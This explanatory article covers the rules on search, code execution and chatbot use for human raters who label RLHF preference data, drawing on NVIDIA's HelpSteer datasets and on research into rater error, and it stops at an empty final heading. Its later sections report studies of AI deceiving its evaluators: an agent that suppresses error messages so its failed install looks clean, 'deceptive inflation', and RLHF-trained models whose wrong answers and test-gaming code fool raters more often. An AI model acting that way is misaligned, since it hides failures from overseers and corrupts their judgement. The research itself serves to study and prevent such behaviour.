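# Which tools human raters may use when labelling preference data for AI training

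## How preference labels are made and where tools come in

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgements. A person reads a prompt and two AI-written responses, then records which response is better and often by how much. This record is a preference label. The person, who is usually paid, is a rater (often also called an "annotator" or "labeller"). Developers collect thousands of these labels, train a second model on them, and use its scores to guide the chatbot's training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

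Raters often don't know the answer to a prompt, so projects set rules about what they may consult. Projects usually allow search engines and often let raters run code, but many forbid chatbots. The reasons for this distinction depend on what happens to a label after the rater submits it.

### One label from start to finish

The chip maker NVIDIA publishes both its preference data and the instructions its raters used, which makes its pipeline easy to follow. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes about 40,000 labelled pairs. The prompts come from real people's chatbot conversations, and for each prompt, two different models from a pool of 17 each wrote a response.

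In one example from the instructions, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. Response 1 gives the winner as Spain, on 13 July in Munich. Response 2 gives it as England, on 14 July in Berlin. Spain won, on 14 July in Berlin, so Response 1 contains two mistakes and Response 2 only one. But Response 2 is wrong about the winner, which is what the user asked about, so under the instructions raters should prefer Response 1.

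The rater picks a number from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better). The scale has no zero. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which describes NVIDIA's previous dataset, explains that leaving out zero was meant to stop raters from avoiding a choice. A separate option covers pairs in which both responses are too bad to rank. The rater also writes a justification of one or two sentences.

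Three to five raters label each pair independently. If four raters give the football pair −3, −2, −2 and +1 (the last perhaps counted only mistakes), NVIDIA averages the three scores that are closest together and rounds the result to −2. In the 2024 dataset, scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3 led NVIDIA to exclude a pair, because even the closest three span four points. NVIDIA also leaves a pair out of training if its average rounds to zero, as with scores of −1, −1 and 1.

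This filtering greatly raises inter-rater agreement, meaning how often, or how closely, different raters give the same label to the same item. Wang and colleagues measured it on the 2024 data with a weighted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and that penalises a disagreement between −3 and +3 far more than one between −1 and +1. The raw labels scored 0.489. Dropping outliers and widely spread pairs raised the score to 0.843, and then dropping the zeros raised it to 0.878. Some of the rise is automatic, because the filtering removes pairs on which raters disagreed. High agreement also doesn't show that the labels are accurate, since three raters who paste the same pair into the same chatbot and copy its verdict will tend to agree closely whether or not the verdict is right.

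Next comes the reward model, a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a single score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model connects these scores to the labels. It gives the probability that raters prefer response A to response B as

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

so only the difference between the two scores matters. Say the reward model currently gives the Spain response 1.5 and the England response 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula turns it into a probability of 0.73 that raters prefer Spain. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the label the raters chose. That comes to 0.31 if the label favours Spain and 1.31 if it favours England. The push on the score difference is proportional to the probability the model gave to the other outcome, which is 0.27 for the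 right label and 0.73 for the wrong one. So in this case a wrong label pulls 2.7 times as hard as a right one. NVIDIA's preferred version also multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference, and a wrong "much better" then counts three times as much as a wrong "slightly better".

The last step is training the chatbot itself. In NVIDIA's setup, the chatbot writes four responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. No rater looks at these responses. Wang and colleagues used one of the new reward models to raise a Llama model's score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0.

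All of this assumes that each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) spells out. If 73 people in 100 prefer response A to response B, the best-fitting score difference is about +1. Suppose that 40 of the 100 instead ask the same chatbot and copy its verdict, which is B, while the other 60 split as before. B then gets 56 votes, and the fitted difference falls to about −0.25. The reward model now reflects the chatbot's verdict, and the data doesn't show which labels were copied from it.

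### What a label records

For the football question, a developer would want the Spain answer to score higher even if most people believed that England won, so the population's preferences aren't really the target. The −3 to +3 scale combines several kinds of judgement, and a tool can help with some more than others.

Some labels record the rater's own taste. For example, a rater may prefer a brisk short story to a slow one. NVIDIA's instructions reserve "slightly better" for cases like this, where the difference is minor or "a matter of personal preference". The rater has nothing to look up, and asking a chatbot which story is better would replace the rater's taste with the chatbot's answer.

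Other labels record whether a response did what the prompt asked. If the user asked for a table and the response gives a bullet list, the rater can see the failure in the response itself. A word counter might help with a length limit, but raters mostly need to read carefully.

A rater who doesn't follow football can't tell which of the two football answers is correct by reading them. Both give a team, a date and a city, and both are worded with equal confidence. The information that decides the label isn't in either answer, but a search finds it in seconds. Similarly, code can look tidy to a rater who reads it but fail when somebody runs it.

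Much of a rater's work is judging correctness. Wang and colleagues searched raters' justifications for words such as "accurate", "incorrect" and "missing", and found correctness-related words in 49.4% of them overall and 62.4% in science and engineering. This count is crude and probably misses a lot. For code, raters had to weigh comments and coding style as well as correctness, so each label combined several judgments. A reward model trained on those labels alone picked the correct solution only 54.8% of the time on the coding part of JudgeBench, which scores only correctness. Wang and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on style explains this result, but they didn't test that separately.

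The case for AI help also looks strongest for judgements of correctness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes preference data that people and language models curated together, reports that people working without language model tools had lower agreement rates than models under human guidance, particularly on objective tasks.

### The kinds of tool, and who decides

Projects choose from roughly these options:

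- No tool at all. The rater has the prompt, the responses and their own knowledge.
- References that the project supplies. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, describe a rating page at the Chinese content platform RedNote that shows retrieved notes next to the responses. This saves the rater a search, but somebody (or some retrieval system) has already decided which sources count.
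- A search engine, where the rater picks both the query and the source.
- A calculator, or a way to run code. Running a program can expose a wrong result, although it won't settle whether the program is readable.
- A language model assistant of the rater's own choosing, typically a chatbot in another browser tab. The project generally can't tell which model the rater used or what the rater asked it.
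- An assistant built into the rating page. Here the project picks the model and controls what it displays. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built one at Google DeepMind for checking facts, and could show or hide its search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence separately.

In practice, a tool can belong to more than one category. RedNote's page of "references" also displays an analysis of what the user wanted, written by the model under training, so the page is partly an AI assistant. In the experiments of Jain and colleagues, "unassisted" meant without the AI assistant, and those raters could still research online.

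Up to three parties have a say in the rules. The developer usually writes the instructions. NVIDIA's allowed search and barred language models. A labelling company then recruits and manages the raters. For NVIDIA, Scale AI handled the general, science and code pairs and Translated handled the multilingual ones, and both companies took their own measures to keep language models out of the work. Sometimes a rule is added only after a problem. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a pilot in which one rater turned out to be using a language model. The researchers then added warnings to their guidelines and told the annotation service to enforce a strict ban. A crowdwork platform such as Prolific, where Jain and colleagues found their raters, supplies people directly, so the researchers have to write the task's rules themselves and have no labelling company to train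 or supervise the raters.

### Two routes to deference

A rater defers when they adopt an AI's claim or verdict in place of their own judgement. This isn't always bad, since the AI may be right where the rater would have been wrong. Over-reliance is the harmful case, in which deference makes the rater less accurate, when the AI is wrong, than the rater would have been without it. Jain and colleagues measure it by taking the items that the assistant got wrong and comparing raters' errors on them with and without the assistant. (Under-reliance is the reverse problem: the assistant is right and the rater still gets the item wrong.)

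Raters can over-rely on a tool even when their overall accuracy barely changes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had groups of three raters judge 3,957 safety-related items. When raters saw a list of candidate answers from a model, their overall accuracy went from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items that the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Over-reliance would produce this pattern, but the results don't prove it, because Shi and colleagues treat the comparison as observational and sorted the items by the model's standalone answers, which could differ from the advice a given rater saw.

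Raters can defer to the response they are judging, because a fluent, well-organised answer sounds right. Wu and colleagues give a case from RedNote in which a user asks about bumps on a succulent's leaves. One response correctly identifies the disease as anthracnose but calls it bacterial, attaches a citation to that claim and recommends antibiotics. Anthracnose is fungal, so antibiotics won't help. Most people wouldn't notice the mistake, and the rest of the answer, about isolating the plant and watering it less, sounds sensible.

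Training can make this worse, because a reward model trained on labels that reward convincing errors will reward them too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on an imperfect reward became better at persuading human evaluators even when their answers were wrong. As a check, the researchers also trained on a reward that tracked true correctness, which increased correctness, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were less convincing and evaluators more often said they were unsure.

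Tools also come in when a rater pastes the prompt and both responses into a chatbot, asks which is better, and copies the verdict. That chatbot may be one of the models that wrote the responses, or a close relative of one, and models tend to favour their own writing. Even an unrelated model is a poor substitute for an independent human judgement. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between human and model errors. Their items weren't preference pairs, so the exact figures may not carry over, but a label copied from a model probably loses much of the value of a human label. Chatbots also tend to give reasons for their verdicts, and Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that raters may over-rely on an assistant that gives them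 the answer with a persuasive explanation.

A ban on chatbots closes only the second of these routes, and only if raters obey it. Raters still have to read the responses they judge, which are themselves AI output. If search engines are banned too, the rater of the anthracnose answer has little to go on except how it sounds. Allowing search lets the rater look the disease up, but it doesn't stop anyone from opening a chatbot instead. Teaching raters to distrust the responses they judge doesn't stop that either, since a rater can be suspicious of both responses and then trust a third model's conclusions about them.

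RedNote's procedure shows both sides of the trade-off. Wu and colleagues worried that raters would trust the automated scoring system's reasoning too much, so they split them into two groups. The blind group sees only the query and the answer, so the system's verdict can't sway them, but they may miss mistakes that are fluently written. The assisted group also sees the system's reasoning and citations, which can help them catch the mistake about the fungus but can also mislead them if the reasoning is bad. Senior experts decide only the cases where the groups disagree, so they never see an error that convinces both groups.

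## What published rules allow and forbid

The clearest published rule comes from the NVIDIA project behind the football example. In their paper on the 2025 dataset, Wang and colleagues write that raters "are encouraged to use internet search" to check claims but "prohibited from using LLM tools". (LLM stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots.)

This rule applied to more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. They labelled 40,476 pairs, with three to five raters on each pair, so each rater gave about 20 to 30 labels on average, or somewhat more if the pairs that NVIDIA discarded are counted. The raters worked for Scale AI and Translated, so NVIDIA didn't manage them directly. Many raters had little chance to pick up unwritten habits from so few labels, which makes the exact wording of their instructions important.

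### What NVIDIA's raters may look up

Wang and colleagues also publish the guidelines given to raters, which are more specific about search. Raters may use a public search engine to find public, non-paywalled sources for checking whether a response is factually accurate.

The limit on paywalls matters most for the 4,918 science and engineering pairs, whose raters needed a degree in a relevant subject. A chemist with university access to a journal would have to find the same fact on a free page. Wang and colleagues don't explain this limit, but perhaps they wanted others to be able to open the same source.

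Raters flag and skip prompts that need information from after July 2024, such as which country won the most gold medals at the 2024 Summer Olympics. They do the same with requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. These rules remove many of the prompts for which choosing a source would be hardest, and leave mostly settled facts that a free web page can confirm. Anyone running a project that kept the medical questions would have to think harder about which pages raters should trust.

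Even settled facts can go out of date. One example in the guidelines is how many times Spain has won the European football championship. A response that answers "three times" and lists 1964, 2008 and 2012 was correct until July 2024, when Spain won again. Raters should mark it as outdated and lower its correctness score, unless the response makes clear how recent its information is. A rater relying on memory could easily miss that the answer has changed.

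Looking something up can change a label substantially. NVIDIA tells raters to prefer the shorter response slightly when two seem tied, and to rate a response "much better" when it is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. Suppose two explanations of a chemical reaction read equally well, but the shorter one (Response 1) names the wrong product. A rater who doesn't check would probably give the pair −1 (Response 1 slightly better), while one who searches and finds the mistake should give it +3 (Response 2 much better).

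Neither the paper's statement of the rule nor the guidelines mention running code, which is surprising because 8,857 of the pairs are about code and their raters needed work experience in software engineering. Some raters may well have run the programs and others may have only read them, but the labels don't show which.

### Using a chatbot and copying from one

NVIDIA's paper bans *using* language model tools, but the only sentence on the subject in its guidelines is "copying any AI-generated content is strictly prohibited (such as from ChatGPT)".

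A rater who isn't sure whether a response explains osmosis correctly might ask a chatbot, read its answer, decide that Response 2 is better and write the justification in their own words. This breaks the rule in the paper, but arguably not the one in the guidelines, because the rater hasn't copied any text. Pasting the chatbot's explanation into the justification breaks both rules. It is less clear whether a rater breaks the rule in the guidelines by asking the chatbot which response is better and entering its verdict. The label is copied, but a rater could honestly doubt that "content" includes a choice on a seven-option menu.

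NVIDIA almost certainly meant the broader ban. An appendix to the paper describes measures both labelling companies took to stop raters from "using LLMs as part of the annotation workflow", which would include consulting a chatbot as well as copying from it. The companies may have explained this to raters during training. But a developer who reused NVIDIA's guidelines word for word would impose only the narrower ban.

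The guidelines may focus on copying because raters have to write a lot of text that a chatbot could produce in seconds. For each pair, they write 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each response and 10 to 50 words on their preference. That is 110 to 550 words in total, in complete sentences with no spelling or grammar mistakes.

Licensing is another likely motive. NVIDIA releases the dataset under a licence that allows commercial use, and Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms can restrict the commercial use of data labelled by GPT-4. Some of the prompts came from old ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers replaced ChatGPT's replies in them with other models' replies so that no ChatGPT text remained. Raters who pasted in justifications from ChatGPT would have reintroduced such text.

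This is a guess about motives, because Wang and colleagues give no reason where they state the ban. They come closest in their introduction, where they criticise datasets labelled by GPT-4 alone. Besides the licensing problem, they argue that the quality of such data can't exceed GPT-4's accuracy as a judge, and that GPT-4 prefers its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. The same objections would apply to labels that a human rater copies from GPT-4.

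Both versions of the rule leave it unclear whether raters may use certain tools. Search engines often put an AI-written summary above their results, so a rater who follows the advice to search can read a language model's answer without opening a chatbot. Grammar checkers and translation services may also run on language models, and the raters of the 8,063 multilingual pairs had obvious uses for both. The guidelines don't mention any of these. It would be clearer to tell raters not to ask a language model about the prompt, the responses or the justification, and to skip AI summaries and open the sources instead.

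Labelling companies can also impose their own rules. The paper's appendix describes in some detail how Scale AI and Translated handle pay, complaints and appeals, but it has only one sentence on their measures against language model use and doesn't name any of those measures. A rater's contract could be stricter than NVIDIA's guidelines, and readers of the paper alone wouldn't know.

### Why the missing links matter

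NVIDIA tells raters not to include links used for fact-checking in their justifications or in their longer comments on each response. This fits with its other format rules, such as the requirement that every justification open with a set phrase stating which response is better and by how much.

Leaving out links may also make the justifications more useful for training. Wang and colleagues used the 2024 dataset to train a model to write a justification and then name the better response. If the justifications had been full of links, the model might have learned to cite pages it had never opened.

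The drawback is that the justification no longer shows how the rater checked anything. For the football pair, a rater might write that Response 1 is better because it names the right winner, despite getting the date and city wrong. The justification would read the same whether they had found this on a news site, remembered watching the final or asked a chatbot.

With a link, a second person could open the page and see whether it supports the claim. They could also notice if three raters who agreed had all relied on the same mistaken blog post, because without links their labels look like independent checks. The rule also undercuts the limit on paywalled sources, since others can inspect a free page more easily only if they know which page it was.

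A link would give a reviewer something to check, though it wouldn't prove that the rater had done the research, because a chatbot can supply links too. A separate box for sources would record the links without cluttering the justification.

### When the project wants an opinion

Some projects don't want raters to look things up at all. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) presents Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons. Its 3,603 raters, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, chose their favourite of four responses to each prompt.

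The instructions tell raters to rely solely on their own opinion and to ignore what the company might value. Raters should also avoid being influenced by "social media trends, news articles, or other sources of information". This seems to rule out searching for help with a choice, although the instructions mention neither search engines nor AI tools. A chatbot would naturally count as another source of information, but raters have to infer this.

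This approach makes sense for many choices, such as one between two short stories, where the rater has nothing to look up. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. One response offers comfort through the user's faith, and another reminds them that healing takes time.

Zhang and colleagues also have evidence suggesting that chatbots would be particularly harmful here. They surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries, showing each person 20 everyday prompts with responses written to express different values. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. People within each country varied widely in the values they preferred. The models' English answers were much more alike, leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

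The experiment measured what models write, not what they would recommend to a rater choosing between responses. Still, if many raters asked chatbots for advice, their choices would probably drift in the same direction. The dataset would then lose some of the variety Meta built it to capture. Given that risk, it's odd that the instructions don't name chatbots.

Asking raters only for their opinion can also let factual errors go unnoticed. Some of the prompts ask for general knowledge or travel recommendations, where a response can be appealing but wrong, and a rater who follows the instructions has no reason to check. The labels are good evidence of what people like, but developers shouldn't treat them as evidence of which response is accurate.

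### The rules side by side

Rules about chatbots are fairly new because chatbots only recently became popular. Anthropic released an early set of preference data in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, so its raters had no widely used chatbot available. The volunteer project OpenAssistant released its dataset in April 2023. Wang and colleagues criticise both datasets for low-quality labels, partly because of limited checks on the people who produced them.

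By late 2023, developers were trying two remedies. The UltraFeedback and Nectar datasets replaced human raters with GPT-4. Once a model could do the labelling, developers had less reason to pay people who might secretly use one. NVIDIA kept human raters for its first HelpSteer dataset, and gave them fuller guidelines, a training course and a test to pass before joining.

Under NVIDIA's 2024 ranking guidelines, raters should search the internet when they are unsure whether something is correct. The guidelines contain no rule on language models, but this doesn't show that NVIDIA allowed raters to use them, since Scale AI also managed those raters and could have banned chatbots separately.

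*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the opposite policy, under which raters may use search engines and language models but may not leave the labelling entirely to the models. Community Alignment instead asks raters for their own opinion, without any outside information.

In the table below, "not mentioned" means that the published instructions neither allow nor forbid the tool.

| Project | Date | Search | Running code | Language models | Stated reason |
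|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues | 2024 | Raters should search when unsure about correctness | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Search settles doubts about correctness |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | 2025 | Encouraged, using free public sources | Not mentioned | Paper bans use; guidelines ban copying | Search is for checking facts; no reason given with the ban |
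| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 2025 | Allowed, and required for fact-checking | Raters have a language model run the code | Allowed, but not full reliance | Tools aid the rater, who stays responsible for the judgement |
| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | Collected 2025, published 2026 | Not named, but raters should avoid outside information | Not mentioned | Not named, but raters should avoid outside information | Labels should reflect the rater's own opinion |

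The three projects that favour search do so to different degrees, which matters most when a rater is confident and wrong. A rater who is certain that England won Euro 2024 isn't "unsure", so the 2024 NVIDIA rule wouldn't prompt them to search. The 2025 guidelines say raters "may" search, which leaves the choice to them. Only a requirement like Skywork's would make this rater look up the answer.

### How often papers report their rules

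Four projects can't show what is normal across the field, and many researchers publish much less about their raters. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined papers, from the main language technology conferences, in which people evaluated longer pieces of AI-written text. This differs from labelling training data, but in both activities people judge AI responses under written instructions, and the results are hard to interpret without knowing those instructions.

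The researchers read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 and checked each for 20 details, such as the number of raters and how much they earned. They expected most papers to report 15 or 16 of the details, but the median paper reported 7. Only five reported more than 13, and none reported all 20.

About 52% of the papers included the guidelines or instructions that raters received. Only 28% shared the rating page, as a picture or as code, and 22% described any procedure for ensuring label quality. The researchers gave credit for any information at all, so these figures may overstate the quality of the reporting.

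Mei and colleagues don't record which tools raters were allowed to use, so their study doesn't show how many papers state a rule on tools. None of the 37 questions on their full checklist covers whether raters could search the web, run code or consult a language model. The template paragraph they suggest for describing an evaluation doesn't cover tools either, although it does point readers to the full guidelines in an appendix.

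The 48% of papers that described no instructions to raters presumably didn't state a rule on tools, so at most about half of the papers could have done so. The true share is probably much lower, since even detailed guidelines like NVIDIA's from 2024 can leave out language models. The limit is approximate because the people who coded the papers sometimes disagreed. On yes-or-no questions in a training exercise, three of them matched the lead researchers' agreed answers 81% of the time. Mei and colleagues also had a language model code the rest of their collection, but it matched the human coders on the guidelines question only half the time, so they didn't report its answers.

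The missing information is a particular problem when researchers use human ratings to test an AI judge, meaning a language model that scores responses in place of people. Mei and colleagues estimate that people and AI judges rated the same qualities in 4% of the relevant papers at EMNLP, a large conference, in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. If the human raters consulted chatbots, the researchers would partly be comparing one language model with another. The AI judge could then seem to agree well with people even if it was often wrong, and readers who don't know what the raters were allowed to use can't rule this out.

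## Why web search and code execution are usually allowed

If a rater misses a mistake in a response, the response gets credit for being correct, and training then makes similar mistakes more likely. Raters can catch some of these mistakes by searching the web or, when the response contains code, by running it.

Both tools also leave the decision with the rater. A web page that gives the result of a football match doesn't mention either response, so the rater still has to compare them and decide how much each mistake matters. A chatbot can compare the responses and pick the better one. This difference probably explains why a project can ban chatbots and still encourage search, though it is shrinking now that search pages often include AI-written answers.

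### Rewarding what the rater can see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when raters see only part of what an AI did. In one example, a human evaluator reads the log of an AI agent installing software. The agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install another package, CUDA. If that fails, the log shows an error message, unless the agent has added a short instruction that discards error messages. An evaluator who sees no message can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install CUDA. If they think it likely enough that the agent never tried, they prefer the clean log to one with an error, and training on their choices teaches the agent to hide its errors.

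Lang and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry formula to the value that the rater expects each response to have, instead of its true value:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\hat{G}(A) - \hat{G}(B))}}, \qquad \hat{G}(A) = \sum_{s} b(s \mid o_A)\,G(s)$$

Here $o_A$ is what the rater observes about response A, and $s$ is one possibility for what is actually true. The rater gives $s$ a probability $b(s \mid o_A)$, and $G(s)$ is what the response would be worth if $s$ were true. $\beta$ measures how reliably the rater picks the response that seems better, and is 1 in the example below.

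Suppose response A supports its main claim with a citation the model invented. A is worth 0, but would be worth 2 if the citation were real. Response B is honest but less impressive, and is worth 1. A rater who looks nothing up is 90% sure the citation is real, so they value A at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. That is 0.8 more than B, so the formula gives a 0.69 probability that they prefer A. If they knew the citation was fake, the probability would be 0.27.

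If the rater can search, and searching exposes the invention 80% of the time but changes nothing else, the probability that the rater prefers A falls to 0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.69, or about 0.35.

A reward model trained on many such labels learns to score A 0.8 higher than B if the raters are unaided, and about 0.6 lower if they search. A should score 1 lower, so the model trained with search puts the responses in the right order, but its gap understates how bad the invention is. The order would be right as long as searching exposed the invention more than about 45% of the time.

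Adding more raters is no substitute for search. If three unaided raters label the pair independently, a majority prefers A with probability 0.77, which is worse than relying on one of them. If all three search, the probability falls to 0.29. A majority vote makes labels less accurate when most raters make the same mistake, although it helps when raters are usually right.

When raters can search, training also rewards the model for citing real sources. An unaided rater can't tell a real citation from an invented one, and prefers response A 69% of the time whichever it contains. A rater who checks the citation prefers A 73% of the time when it is real and 35% when it is invented.

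Lang and colleagues accept that these numbers are only illustrative and that real raters are less consistent than the formula assumes, but they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

Lang and colleagues also prove a more general result, which assumes that what raters see is fully determined by what happened. If the behaviour raters score highest isn't truly the best, and the best behaviour scores lower, then the highest-scoring behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In deceptive inflation, the AI scores higher than it would by behaving in the best way, and raters overestimate its work by more. In overjustification, the AI gives up some real value so that raters underestimate it less. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

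A chatbot might pad a correct answer with quotations because suspicious raters won't trust a short one. Search would help here too, since a rater who can confirm the short answer doesn't need the quotations.

Letting raters look things up seems much more practical than leaving them without tools and correcting for their mistaken beliefs afterwards. Lang and colleagues tested such a correction in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour, and the corrected method found it in three. But the correction requires an exact description of raters' beliefs, which differ from person to person. Even with a perfect description, raters' choices may not contain enough information to recover the right answer.

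### How many errors raters miss

The rater in the worked example trusts the citation because it looks real. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone has a similar effect. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In hidden prompts, they instructed the models to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use simpler or more complex language. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each response, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves.

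| Tone of the response | Responses in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Responses in which the researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers marked the most. The researchers' figures are rough, because 300 examples across five styles leaves about 60 per style, and the researchers knew what they were testing. But a few disputed cases can't explain a gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

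Crowdworkers also seem to have marked some errors based on their general impression of a response. Hosking and colleagues showed them some responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. These should have contained about as many factual errors as the other responses, but crowdworkers marked more.

These raters were told to use Wikipedia or Google to check the facts in each response. The experiment therefore shows how much raters can miss even when told to look things up, rather than what they miss without tools.

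Raters in a more recent test still missed many errors. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of long factual answers and inserted false statements by hand into one answer of each pair. Three non-expert raters called 18% of the pairs ties and chose the accurate answer in 76.8% of the rest, or about 63% of all pairs.

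Raters can make mistakes even with the evidence in front of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For each task, they received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,700 words), a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of the answers. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. To read the whole passage in that time, they would have had to read about five times faster than most people do.

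The researchers compared arguments from a model before and after RLHF, on questions that both versions got wrong. With a reward model built for this task, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% before training to 65.1% after. With a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model's accuracy barely improved in either case.

Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the project's code and found that the reward model was never given the passage, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. The model being trained was given only a shortened passage, and for about 86–88% of questions the missing text contained information it needed to answer.

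Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original ended at about 50%. When they removed the full passage but kept the other changes, accuracy fell to little better than chance. They didn't repeat the tests on people. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional, because real raters can't check everything either.

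The original figures still show that people often accept a well-argued wrong answer, but standard training may not produce such arguments as readily as the experiment suggested. The re-run also fits the argument for giving judges evidence, since a reward model without the passage has almost no way to reward the right answer. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from giving the judge the passage, because Chandna and colleagues restored it to both models at once.

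### What running the code adds

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public website where people judge programs by using them. A visitor describes what they want, and two anonymous models each write a program. The site runs both, and the visitor can click through the resulting web page or game and edit the code before voting. The site shows neither result until both are ready, so that voters don't reward the faster model.

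In one example, a user asks for a photo gallery website and gets two programs. Both look reasonable as text, but only one produces a working grid of high-resolution pictures. A rater who only read the code would have trouble choosing between them.

The site collected more than 14,000 conversations in about five months. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes, leaving out short conversations and any without code execution, so they can't compare these votes with votes from people who only read the code.

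Zhuo and colleagues did make this comparison with AI judges. Fifteen language models predicted the human votes, first from the code alone and then with error logs and screenshots as well. Thirteen were more accurate with the extra information. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. The other two, both from the InternVL3 family, got worse, and the larger one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The researchers suggest that some models don't handle a mixture of text and images reliably.

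Some of the improvement is unsurprising, because the human voters had seen the programs run, and a judge with the same information should agree with them more. The comparison suggests that seeing programs run affects which ones people prefer, but it doesn't measure whether their labels become more accurate.

The programming experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* shows that raters who can run code still make many mistakes. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program correctly solved a difficult problem, and they could write and run their own tests. They misjudged 31.3% of the programs the model wrote before RLHF and 45.7% of those it wrote afterwards, even though they spent slightly longer on each of the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

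The reason seems to be the kind of tests the students wrote. The benchmark averages 34 tests per problem, but students in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 on average, with simple inputs. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded the model during training for passing each problem's two simplest tests. The trained model's wrong programs could then pass every test a student wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's program fooled the student even though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's passed 58.3%.

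The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which made students rely even more on their tests. Chandna and colleagues note that the training setup cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. So the size of the effect is uncertain here too.

A rater learns very little about whether a program is correct by running it once on an easy input. Raters need to try awkward inputs, such as an empty list or a very large number, or the project could supply tests. Raters learn much more from using a web page or a game, because most of what matters is visible on the screen.

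### Testing the tools on AI judges

To test whether tools make labels more accurate, researchers need pairs of responses where they already know which is better. Findeis and colleagues tested AI judges this way. In their system, a language model first decides which tools, if any, are worth using. For factual answers, the system splits a response into separate claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, and searches the web for evidence about it. For code, it writes tests and runs them.

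| Task | Instructions to the judge | Correct without tools | Correct with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Short | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | Detailed | 78% | 80% |
| Difficult programming problems | Detailed | 38% | 72% |

Each programming pair contained a correct solution from the benchmark and a wrong one written by GPT-4. Without tools, the judges picked the wrong one more often than they would have by guessing. Findeis and colleagues suspect this is because models favour writing like their own. Running the code largely overcame the problem, since whether a program passes a test doesn't depend on its style.

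For factual answers, detailed instructions alone raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 78%, and adding search gained only two more points. Instructions seem to matter for people too. Hosking and colleagues found that when raters first checked a response for specific errors, their overall scores followed those errors more closely than the scores of raters who judged only overall quality. A project that allows search should probably also tell raters to check the main facts before they choose.

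The tools didn't always help. On 116 hard school maths problems, a judge with detailed instructions and no tools beat every judge with tools. On simple programming tasks, where the better judges were right more than 97% of the time without tools, tools reduced accuracy by up to 9%. Findeis and colleagues think that running the code may have introduced errors.

It's unclear how much of this carries over to human raters. The AI system checks a long list of claims without tiring, while a human rater might look up two or three and guess the rest. People may also gain less from running code if they don't share the judges' preference for GPT-4's style.

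### When looking things up isn't enough

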